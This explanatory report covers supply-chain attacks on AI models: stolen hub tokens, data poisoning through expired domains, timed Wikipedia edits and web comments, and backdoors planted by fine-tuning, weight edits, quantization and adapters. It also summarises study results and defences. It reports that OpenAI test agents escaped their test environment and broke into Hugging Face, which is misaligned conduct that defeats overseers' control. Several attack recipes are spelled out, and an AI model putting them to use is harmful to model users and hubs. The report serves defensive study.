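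A thief with such a token could have replaced the weights in the genuine repository. Users would still have seen the right account name, the usual description and the model's real download count. Checking for impersonation would have revealed nothing wrong, and anyone who loaded the latest version would have received the thief's files. Pinning an earlier version would have protected existing users, but new users would have needed a safeguard that the thief could not forge with the token alone, such as a signature made with a separate key.

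Lasso told the affected organizations, and several of them, including Meta and Google, revoked the tokens. That fixed those leaks, but attackers still target tokens. HiddenLayer told anyone who had run the fake Privacy Filter on Windows to replace every saved password, key and token, because the malware could have stolen them. If a victim also publishes models, the stolen credentials may give the attacker access to the victim's real publishing account.

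### The safetensors conversion bot

HiddenLayer's *Silent Sabotage* (2024) examined a Hugging Face service that converted models from pickle to safetensors, a safer format. When a user entered the name of a repository, the service loaded the repository's pickle file and saved the weights as safetensors. A bot account then submitted the converted file to the repository's owner for approval.

HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could steal the bot's token by submitting a malicious pickle file, because the service loaded each file it received. The attacker could then propose altered weights to other repositories in the bot's name. Owners still had to accept the changes, but they had little reason to distrust a bot that had already made many legitimate proposals, and few would have compared billions of converted weights with the originals.

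The danger came from a trusted service opening strangers' files on a machine that also held a valuable token, not from the safetensors format. An operator can reduce this danger by converting files with a restricted loader and keeping the token on a separate machine that never opens uploaded files.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

A hub also opens uploaded files for other purposes, for example to preview a dataset or make it searchable. In July 2026, AI agents used this kind of processing to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing the agents' ability to attack computer systems and had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents got out of the test environment through a weakness in a server that supplied software packages. OpenAI assessed that they were searching for solutions to the test.

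Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the company's dataset processing. One involved a loader that ran code supplied with a dataset, and the other involved a template in the dataset's configuration. The agents used these weaknesses to run commands on a processing machine. They then gained control of the underlying machine, collected credentials for cloud services and clusters, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face has since fixed both weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials.

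The credentials matter most for model integrity. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* mentions a shared credential in system:masters, a group with unrestricted rights over a cluster. The Plain English account adds that the agents read a stored secret containing 136 keys, reached a few source-code repositories and obtained write access. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 other attempts to read stores of credentials and keys.

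On July 16 Hugging Face said it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, the hosted applications on its site. It made a stronger claim about its own software, saying it had "verified" its container images and published packages as clean. According to the Plain English account's summary, a later reconstruction found no unauthorized changes to source code and no unauthorized packages among those released. It also found no sign that the agents had written to a database from any of the machines investigators examined.

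These findings depend on the records that survived. The investigators recovered about 17,600 actions but could not examine any that left no trace. An intruder with administrative rights can sometimes delete or change records, and an unexamined machine provides no evidence either way. The Plain English account therefore calls the results "bounded findings".

It is still unlikely that the agents altered public models. They seem to have wanted test answers, which they could get by reading files, and the recovered record is large. But proving that a model is intact would require comparing its current files with hashes recorded before the intrusion and stored where the agents could not change them. A company that had kept its own copy or list of hashes could do this for the models it uses. A commit hash helps only if the user's software recalculates it from the files received. Otherwise, the user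 is relying on the hub's servers to return the right files.

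## How much poisoned data does it take to compromise a pretrained model?

An attacker who cannot reach a model's files can still influence what the model learns, because developers train language models largely on text that strangers wrote. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used 250 poisoned documents to plant a simple backdoor in models with up to 13 billion parameters. The large models needed no more documents than the small ones. It is much less certain that so few documents could plant a more harmful behavior, or one that survives the rest of a chat model's training.

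### Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

Most research on poisoning assumes that the attacker can already put examples into the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways an outsider could do that.

One attack targets datasets that are lists of links. LAION-5B, for example, consists of five billion image addresses with captions. Publishers of such datasets avoid distributing the images because of storage costs, privacy or copyright, so each user downloads them later from the sites that host them. If a site's domain name has expired by then, anyone can buy it and serve different images at the old addresses. The buyer cannot change the captions but can pick domains whose images have captions that suit the attack.

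In August 2022, Carlini and colleagues checked which expired domains were for sale. For $1,000, an attacker could have bought enough domains to control at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images in each of ten datasets, depending on the dataset. Older datasets were more exposed. Control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two widely used image datasets, would have cost $60. These prices are out of date, but they show that cost was not a barrier to an attack.

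The other way is to target sources that publishers copy at regular intervals, such as Wikipedia. Editors undo most vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random time will probably not reach the copy. But Wikipedia's snapshot program copies articles in a documented order, so an attacker can predict to the minute when it will reach a given article and edit the article just before then. Editors then repair the live article, but the snapshot keeps the poisoned version. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a conservative estimate from Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset.

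### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open training dataset, although developers often give it extra weight. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines poisoning through public comment sections, which cover far more of the web.

They took 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In their own copies of the pages, they replaced those comments with poisoned questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. The program that extracts plain text from a page kept 71.9% of the replacements. Dolma 3's filters for format, language and quality let through 5.5% of what remained. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.13%, the chance that an attempt to poison a random page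 reaches the training data.

To place 250 poisoned documents at that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who targeted only pages with comment sections would need about 6,300 successful posts, which a spam program could easily make.

Both numbers are probably too favorable to the attacker. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real sites, so they did not measure how many comments spam protection or moderators would block, and they tested only one developer's filters. The target of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues, whose poisoned documents each contained hundreds of tokens of gibberish, so a page with one 37-word comment may have much less effect.

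### A share of the data, or a number of documents?

Zhang and colleagues limited the attacker to 0.1% of the training data, or a billion tokens for every trillion. They trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters and tested four attacks, meant to make a model write gibberish, repeat its private instructions, obey harmful requests, or favor a chosen product or false claim. After fine-tuning the models into chatbots, they could still measure the effect of every attack except the one for harmful requests. The gibberish attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the training data was poisoned.

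If an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, large models are fairly safe, because developers usually train them on more text and the attacker would need more poison. But the experiment could not show whether the share or the absolute amount mattered, because every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, so 0.1% was always 100 million tokens of poison.

Souly and colleagues separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the training data by varying the amount of clean data. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and dataset. They trained each combination with 100, 250 or 500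 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each setting, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. To test whether a model had learned to write gibberish after the trigger, Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of its output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly broken. By the end of training, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

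The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its training data. The table shows the same calculation for the other model sizes, also at 20 tokens per parameter. Its last column shows how many documents of this length would make up 0.1% of the data.

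| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 154,800 |

Planting 155,000 long documents is a serious undertaking, while one person could write and post 250. A constant document requirement also makes larger datasets easier to poison, because they draw on more websites where an attacker can leave text. Souly and colleagues suggest that large models make up for the extra clean data by learning from fewer examples.

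### Other behaviors and further training

In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues resumed training the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model from a halfway checkpoint that its developers had released. They taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger of three Latin-sounding words, and varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%. The attack had similar success rates on models trained on the same number of poisoned samples, whatever the share.

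In a related test that used batches made up entirely of poisoned samples, the backdoor became reliable after four batches, or about 4,100 samples rather than 250. An attacker might need fewer samples if they were spread more thinly, since the model needed more of them when each batch held more. The result still supports a roughly constant count for a given behavior and training setup, but it gives no reason to treat 250 as a universal threshold.

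The German backdoor also faded slowly when training continued on clean text. Its success rate fell over at least 1,700 further steps, at a speed that depended on how Souly and colleagues had mixed in the poison. They tried only three mixtures and did not infer a general rule from them.

They also didn't put their poisoned models through the full training that turns a pretrained model into a chat model. As a simple substitute, they fine-tuned the poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, which brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. But those examples targeted the backdoor's behavior, and a developer who didn't know about the backdoor might not have suitable examples.

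### How far the 250-document result reaches

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accepts the result but points out that it does not prove that 250 documents could make a leading model steal data. Many current models are far larger than 13 billion parameters, and gibberish is an easy behavior to learn and one that a victim would notice at once.

Newer evidence suggests that harder behaviors need more poison. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them on clean data to act as AI agents. The backdoor made the agent download and run an attacker's script. With a rare string as the trigger and 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned (about 500,000 short documents), one 4-billion-parameter agent did this on 20% of the test prompts.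 With 2,500 poisoned documents, the rate was 1.4%. Both rates count a prompt if the backdoor worked in at least one of 32 attempts.

Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is imperfect because Hu and colleagues measured success after all the later training and ran the smaller test only once. They also gave every model the same amount of data, so their results cannot show whether this behavior depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the data. Their paper cites Souly and colleagues' backdoors as surviving fine-tuning, but in the Pythia test they did not survive.

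The attack's success depended heavily on the trigger. When Hu and colleagues replaced the rare string with file paths containing the word "anthropic" and kept the poisoning rate at 0.1%, the success rate against the 4-billion-parameter agents rose to 92.7%. An attacker would not have to plant this trigger after deployment, because it can appear in the user's own request.

Results from 2026 also conflict on whether larger models are easier to poison. In the file-path test, success rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues trained models to favor one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and found that the bias survived instruction tuning better in their smallest model than in a much larger one. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the pretrained 1.3-billion-parameter model chose the favored company 19 percentage points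 more often than a clean model did, but the gap shrank to 2.6 points after instruction tuning. In the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, it fell only from 18.6 to 7.4 points. The two studies planted different behaviors and their model sizes barely overlap, so neither trend is a good basis for predicting what would happen in a model a hundred times larger.

The share of poisoned data still matters to an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a fraction *ε* of the training data and measured Δ, the relative rise in the model's perplexity on clean text. They found that Δ ≈ *Cε*<sup>*a*</sup>, where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. An attacker would therefore need about ten times as much poison to do the same damage to a model with ten times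 the data, other things being equal. Extra clean data probably does not dilute a backdoor in this way, because the trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text and the model learns little there about how to respond to it. Halder and colleagues did not test backdoors, so their results are not evidence for or against the constant count.

### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Fewer people can add to a developer's fine-tuning data than can post on the web. But developers often buy examples from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, and anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model on a public dataset relies on whoever made that dataset.

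Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They saw the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, which they fine-tuned through the company's public service. In datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, 50 to 90 poisoned examples made the model switch to German more than 80% of the time. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

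The number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends on the developer's fine-tuning settings and on the order of the data. A higher learning rate makes each example change the weights more. With 1,000 examples in total, an attack on GPT-3.5-turbo needed about 20 poisoned ones at the highest learning rate tested and about 90 at the lowest. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, enough clean examples afterward reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero.

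*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with other data can strengthen the poisoning. The experiments used small open-weight models and mostly harmless traits, such as a preference for owls or the manner of a 19th-century person. If the effect holds more widely, a low share of poisoned data would not be evidence that a dataset is safe.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

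Developers also fine-tune models (students) on text written by another model (the teacher). In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a teacher can pass on a trait through data with no visible connection to it. They instructed a teacher to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favorite animal much more often than before. A teacher with harmful tendencies could pass them on the same way.

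The transfer worked when teacher and student started from the same base model, or from nearly identical ones, and mostly failed otherwise. In Cloud and colleagues' explanation, learning to imitate the teacher's output pulls the student's weights toward the teacher's. If both started from the same weights, that pull also carries over changes unrelated to numbers, including the one that produced the preference for owls. Training on the same lists changes a student with a different starting point in different ways.

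An attacker using this method would have to know which base model the victim intended to fine-tune and get the victim to train on the attacker's data. The base model is often easy to identify when it is open-weight, because many developers name it on the fine-tuned model's page.

### What hashes and filters can catch

A publisher who distributes a dataset as a list of links can include a hash of each item, recorded when the list was made. Users then discard any download that does not match, so an attacker cannot poison the dataset by buying expired domains and changing their content. Carlini and colleagues recommended this to the maintainers of all ten datasets they studied and reported that six had adopted it. They also supplied the necessary code for the most popular download program. Their count does not cover datasets released since.

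Images that a website has merely resized or recompressed will fail such a hash check, so the user loses good data. The hashes also don't protect against content that was poisoned before the publisher recorded them, such as a malicious edit in a Wikipedia snapshot. For snapshots, Carlini and colleagues suggest copying articles in random order, or holding back recent edits until trusted editors have had time to undo the bad ones. Neither measure would stop a malicious comment that goes unnoticed on a neglected blog for years.

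Filters examine the content itself, but most check for poor writing. Dolma 3's filters removed 94.5% of the extracted pages that carried a poisoned comment, but they also removed 92.8% of the same pages with their original comments, so they were mainly rejecting low-quality pages. Partial filtering is also less useful if an attack needs a constant number of poisoned documents regardless of model size. If a filter caught 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker who needed 250 could plant 25,000, still far fewer than a 13-billion-parameter model would require under the 0.1% assumption.

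Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this and found that it removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. They propose stripping out comments before extracting a page's text, or comparing copies of a page from different dates and treating newly added comments with suspicion.

Poison in ordinary prose is harder to find. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were texts such as software change notes that mentioned in passing which command to run for a certain path. These worked better than imitation chat transcripts, which a filter could recognize by their format. Cloud and colleagues used lists of numbers, which had no meaning for a filter to judge. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoning can survive defenses that inspect or clean the data.

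A person who downloads only the weights cannot use any of these methods. If the developer publishes the training data, as Ai2 does, the user can search it for a known trigger or for text that resembles a known attack.

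## How is hidden behavior put into finished weights?

An attacker can also add a backdoor after pretraining by fine-tuning the model on chosen examples, writing a calculated change straight into its weights, or preparing weights that behave normally until the user compresses or retrains them. Researchers have made all three methods work in laboratories, some with nearly perfect success. There is no publicly known case of someone deliberately planting a learned backdoor in a widely used release, but hardly anyone could find one.

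### Fine-tuning on paired examples

To plant a backdoor by fine-tuning, an attacker trains the model on two versions of the same example with different target outputs. The inputs differ only in the trigger, so the model can fit both versions only by learning to respond to the trigger.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used this method on AI agents, which act by sending requests, called tool calls, to other software. The researchers used a language model to generate roughly 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes programming tasks by running commands, and made two copies of each. One copy gave a date before 2026 and was otherwise unchanged. The other gave the year as 2026 and contained an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials to an attacker. The assistant's replies were the same in both copies, so none mentioned the upload.

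They fine-tuned two chat models from Alibaba, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on both sets of copies, and trained control models on the harmless copies alone. They then tested each model on 1,000 new requests, once with a 2026 date and once with an earlier one. With the 2026 date, Qwen3-4B made the extra call on 99.6% of requests and Qwen3-8B on 99.7%. With the earlier date, the rates were 0.3% and 0.6%, and the control models never made the call. About 96% of the malicious calls came with the command the user wanted.

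None of the fine-tuned models' replies mentioned the upload. When the researchers gave the unmodified model the same call and its result, it mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time. The fine-tuned models had therefore learned to omit it, although nothing in the training rewarded the omission. They had copied replies written for conversations in which no upload took place.

Benchmarks did not expose the backdoor. Averaged over 18 tests, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter models scored between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original. The smaller poisoned models scored 5.9 to 6.6 points below the original, but fine-tuning on the harmless copies produced similar scores, so the drop would not have given a user reason to suspect an attack.

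Pallakonda and colleagues also trained 161 versions of the smaller model with different numbers of poisoned and harmless examples. No backdoor reached their 90% success threshold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, and success became common at about 1,000. That is roughly ten times the number used to train GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German, which fits other evidence that harder behaviors need more poisoned examples. Near the threshold, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training error, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

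Adding more poisoned examples can also make a backdoor easier to detect, because it may start to fire without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered harmless ones, only 7 of the 27 successfully backdoored models fired without the trigger less than 2% of the time, compared with 31 of 36 when harmless examples were at least as numerous. All these results come from one model family with one trigger and one fixed command, so the thresholds may well differ in other settings.

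### Triggers that arrive without the attacker

The traffic-sign attack in *BadNets* required somebody to put a sticker on a sign, but a backdoor can also be triggered by a date or by words the victim types. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) used ordinary words from a profession or hobby as triggers, such as "OBS" and "Twitch" for people who stream video. They generated 2,500 training examples for each trigger. When a question contained the words, the agent looked up stored information about the user and sent it to the attacker's server in a request that looked like a web search. An attacker could publish such a model as a specialist assistant for streamers, who would activate the backdoor when they used it for that purpose.

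The trigger can be a particular person's voice. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech-recognition models to react to the actor Judi Dench, using two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of cloned speech. One model, Whisper-medium, output a fixed phrase instead of a transcript for 90.2% of new clips of her voice and 1.7% of clips of other people. The attack also raised the share of words that Whisper got wrong on one standard test of clean speech from 6.7% to 13.2%. A user who compared the model with the original would have noticed a problem but not known its cause.

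### Why a small edit can change one association

An attacker can also calculate a change to the weights and add it directly. Each layer of a language model multiplies a list of numbers *x*, which represents the text so far, by a matrix of weights *W*. After an edit, the layer uses *W′* = *W* + *D*, where *D* is the attacker's change. In the simplest case *D* is a column of numbers *u* multiplied by a row of numbers *v*, and the layer's output becomes

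*W′x* = *Wx* + *u*(*v·x*).

The quantity *v·x* measures how closely the text's representation *x* matches the pattern *v*. If the attacker chooses *v* to match one subject, *v·x* is large for text about that subject and close to zero for most other text. The layer then adds *u*, which pushes the model toward the attacker's answer, only when the subject comes up. Very few of a benchmark's hundreds or thousands of questions are about that subject, so the average score barely changes.

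Multiplying one column by one row gives a matrix of rank one, and a matrix of rank *r* is the sum of *r* such products. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, but a change of rank 16 can be described with only 131,072 numbers. Most adapters are low-rank changes, so their files are small. In practice, representations of different subjects overlap, so *v·x* is rarely exactly zero, and a careless edit can damage the rest of the model.

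The best-known early demonstration was PoisonGPT. In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security took GPT-J-6B, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, and used a published editing method called ROME to change a single fact, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. The edited model's accuracy on a benchmark of toxic language differed from the original's by 0.1 percentage points. Mithril then uploaded it to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. PoisonGPT showed that ordinary testing can miss an edit, but the false answer did not depend on a trigger, so anyone who asked about the Moon landing would have seen the error.

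### Eighteen attempts at direct editing

In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tried to add a triggered response to 18 models with 124 million to 31 billion parameters, drawn from 14 architecture families. After the trigger, the model only had to produce a short marker word somewhere in its answer.

At the first setting, the edit succeeded on eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B. Larger edits succeeded on two more, OLMo-2-7B and gpt-oss-20b. Gemma-2-2B failed with the original trigger but produced the marker with three other triggers. The remaining seven models never produced it. Three of those failures are weak evidence, because one run stopped after 108 steps, only a reconstructed summary of another remains, and the third used a different, longer target. The other four were completed runs on two Qwen2.5 models, StableLM and a small DeepSeek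 model. Tanveer tried larger edits on three of these four, and they did not help.

Tanveer tried to plant both the marker and a payload more useful to an attacker, a longer text in the form of a tool call, in ten of the models. The tool call was harder to plant, and only GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B produced it exactly. The software around an agent would still have to accept and run the call.

Of the six edited models compared with their originals on eight ordinary prompts, only Phi-2 met the study's standard for low disturbance. Tanveer changed about 0.0002% of its 2.8 billion parameters, or some 5,600 numbers, in five and a half minutes, and the edited model still ranked the same next token first at every position. Phi-4-mini also produced the marker, but the edit badly damaged it, raising its perplexity on the same prompts from about 33 to nearly 10,900. Even for Phi-2, eight prompts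 are far too few to show that the model is otherwise unchanged.

Skilled editing may get better results than this one procedure. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave the editing to AI agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, two language models from Anthropic. Without any training, the agents edited models that judge whether images are safe, and they designed a faint pattern to serve as the trigger. In the completed runs, adding the pattern made the edited models classify as safe 93% to 100% of the images they had previously flagged. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Some edits changed as little as 0.0003% of the weights, and the agents' work cost less than $30 per model. Mythos's safety filter stopped one run. The image-judging models had at most 4 billion parameters, so the results don't show that agents could do the same to a large chat model,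 but they suggest that an attacker no longer needs much expertise.

### Behavior that appears after quantization

A user can test a downloaded model carefully and then run a quantized copy that behaves differently. Simple quantization rounds each weight *w* to the nearest multiple of a step *s*:

*Q(w)* = *s* × round(*w/s*).

Suppose the step is 0.1, so each weight is rounded to the nearest multiple of 0.1. A weight of 0.149 becomes 0.1, while a weight of 0.151 becomes 0.2. The two weights would have had almost the same effect before rounding, but rounding increases the difference between them fiftyfold, from 0.002 to 0.1.

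An attacker can hide malicious behavior by exploiting how quantization rounds a model's millions of weights. The attacker first trains a malicious model, then works out how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value. If weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, for example, any weight between 0.15 and 0.25 becomes 0.2. The attacker then trains the bad behavior away while keeping each weight inside its range. The published full-precision model behaves well, but anyone who quantizes it gets the malicious version back.

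Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) showed in *Mind the Gap* that this works with the GGUF formats people commonly use to run models at home. GGUF's more advanced methods choose the step for a whole block of weights, so an attacker cannot calculate the exact ranges, but approximate ranges were good enough. In one test at full precision, nearly 100% of the code written by the attacked Llama-3.1-8B had no detectable security flaws, compared with 71.5% for the original, so a user comparing the two would have preferred the attacked model. After quantization, only 13.5% to 20% of its code was free of such flaws.

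An honest uploader can produce the malicious GGUF copy unknowingly by converting a model that looks popular, and users may have good reasons to trust that uploader. How well the attack works depends on the quantization method. When Egashira and colleagues applied a version of it to two methods outside GGUF, it still made the model produce insecure code, but an attempt to make the model mention a brand had almost no effect.

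### Adapters that depend on the base model's precision

Adapters let an attacker do harm without touching the base model. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who takes a genuine base model *W*, loads a stranger's adapter *D*, tests the combination *W* + *D*, and then quantizes the base to save memory. The user then runs *Q(W)* + *D*. The adapter is unchanged, but quantization has added rounding errors to the base, and the attacker can train the adapter to respond to them.

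Li and colleagues built adapters for judging whether content is safe, classifying financial news and choosing which function an agent should call. Each was meant to make one kind of wrong decision, such as marking requests about a banned category as safe. At full precision, the content-safety adapter made that mistake on 7.3% of the relevant requests, the same rate as the genuine adapter it was built from. With a quantized base, the rate rose to between 48% and 94%, depending on the method. An ordinary backdoored adapter made the wrong decision 94% of the time even at full precision, so a test on the right kind of request would have caught it.

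The attacker did not need to know the user's exact settings, but the attack became less reliable when those settings differed from the ones used in training. For the content-safety adapter, the attack's success rate fell as low as 25%. The function-choosing adapter also made noticeably more mistakes on ordinary requests under one quantization method.

### Behavior that appears after the user's own training

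Fine-tuning can act as a trigger too. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) trained models to misbehave only after someone else had fine-tuned them. During training, they repeatedly fine-tuned a temporary copy of the model for 50 steps on general examples and measured whether the copy misbehaved. They then adjusted the original so that future fine-tuned copies would misbehave more, while keeping the original's own answers close to those of a harmless model. They also trained the original to misbehave when random noise was added to its weights, which helped the attack work with fine-tuning methods they had not simulated.

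The results depended strongly on the data the user chose for fine-tuning. One version of Phi-2 inserted advertising into 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning. This rose to 65.3% after fine-tuning on a mathematics dataset, but only to 0.6% after fine-tuning on a general set of questions and answers. Perhaps the general examples directly taught the model to answer without advertising.

In another test, the attack made Llama-3.2-3B comply with far more harmful requests after fine-tuning. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, but the unattacked model complied with 11% to 43% of such requests after the same training, compared with 56% to 95% for the attacked one. The attacks on these small models also lowered some benchmark scores. Phi-2's score on a set of science questions fell from 76.3% to 66.5%.

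Merging, in which people add or average the weights of several fine-tuned models, can also change a model's behavior. Li and colleagues cite work in which an attacker trains a payload once and merges it into many adapters for different tasks. Merging then spreads a backdoor that already works rather than activating a dormant one, but a user who tested only the other components would still miss it.

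### Why a test covers only the version tested

The table shows how often the unwanted behavior occurred in the version a user might test and in the version the later step produced.

| Later step | Model | Unwanted behavior | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGUF quantization (Egashira and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | Code with security flaws | 0–0.3% | 80–86.5% |
| Quantizing the base under an adapter (Li and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-4B | The attacker's decision | 0–7.3% | 47.7–100% |
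| Fine-tuning by the user (Gloaguen and colleagues) | Phi-2 | Advertising in answers | 0.3% | 0.6–65.3% |
| Fine-tuning by the user (Gloaguen and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-3B | Obeying harmful requests | 3.1% | 55.5–94.7% |

A good test result for the original file therefore doesn't apply to a quantized, fine-tuned or merged copy. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) points out that a test at the original precision never activates behavior that depends on lower precision. Users have to test the model with the same adapter and quantization settings they will run, and repeat the test when any of these changes.

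Testing only the final copy can also miss a backdoor. In *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), backdoors kept working more than 99% of the time after 8-bit quantization, but the one detector that had found them at full precision no longer did. Conversion can also break a backdoor, as when Tanveer's edited Phi-2 stopped producing the exact marker after a simple form of 8-bit rounding. Users can't predict from these results how conversion will affect an unknown backdoor, so they should examine both versions if they can.

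### Backdoors in the computation graph

Some file formats, such as ONNX, store a model's weights along with its computation graph, the list of operations that turn an input into an output. An attacker can give the graph an extra branch that checks the input for a trigger and, when it finds one, replaces the normal output. Egashira and colleagues include such malicious modules in their summary of known backdoor methods.

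A backdoor built into a model's computational graph may survive fine-tuning, because training changes the weights but not the operations. In 2023, Bober-Irizar and colleagues showed that such backdoors in image classifiers survived even retraining from scratch. HiddenLayer later built similar backdoors into the graphs of several models, including a language model, and called the technique ShadowLogic.

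Safetensors and GGUF files do not normally contain a graph, so users of these formats risk running a backdoor in the graph mainly when they run model code from the repository. Such a backdoor is easier to find than one in the weights, because a reviewer can read the operations and check why each one is there.

### Base models that capture training data

A corrupted base model can also steal information from the person who fine-tunes it. In *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), Feng and Tramèr used the way training changes a weight. For a single example, the change is

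Δ*w* = −*ηgx*,

where *x* is the input to the weight, *g* is an error signal and *η* is the learning rate. The update therefore leaves a scaled copy of the input in the weights. Normally, updates from thousands of other examples blur that copy beyond recognition. Feng and Tramèr prepared neurons that would respond to very few examples and then switch themselves off after the first update, which preserved the copy.

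An attacker who later obtains the fine-tuned weights can compare them with the corrupted base model and recover some of the training examples. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) lists this among the known supply-chain attacks on pretrained models. A hospital or law firm that fine-tuned the corrupted model on private records and published the new weights could expose parts of those records, even if the model never repeated them in an answer. The experiments used image models and small language models of an older type, so it is unclear how much an attacker could recover from a current chat model.

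### What has been found outside laboratories

In the studies described here, researchers made the backdoored weights themselves. PoisonGPT was on a public hub, but researchers had uploaded it as a demonstration. The malicious uploads that security companies found in 2026 relied on loader scripts, pickle files and chat templates.

This absence of known cases is only weak evidence that there are none. The malspark scan of Hugging Face, for example, did not run the models, and a tester who does run one will probably not see the hidden behavior without the trigger. High cost does not explain the absence, since Dabholkar and colleagues' agents worked cheaply. Attackers may have had little need for learned backdoors while a script in the repository could steal passwords directly. That could change as more people give downloaded models access to their files and accounts.

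The closest thing to a suspected case in a major release is DeepSeek-R1, a widely used open-weight model from China. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that the model wrote less secure code when a request mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China. It produced vulnerable code 19% of the time without such a mention, and 27.2% of the time when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The location was irrelevant to the programming task, so the effect looks somewhat like a trigger.

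CrowdStrike suggested that the behavior could be an unintended side effect of training, and did not conclude that DeepSeek had planted it. Chinese rules require AI models to follow official political positions. Training a model to treat certain subjects negatively could also make its work worse when those subjects come up, including by making its code less secure. Researchers have seen a similar effect in other models, where training on one narrow kind of bad behavior caused problems in unrelated areas.

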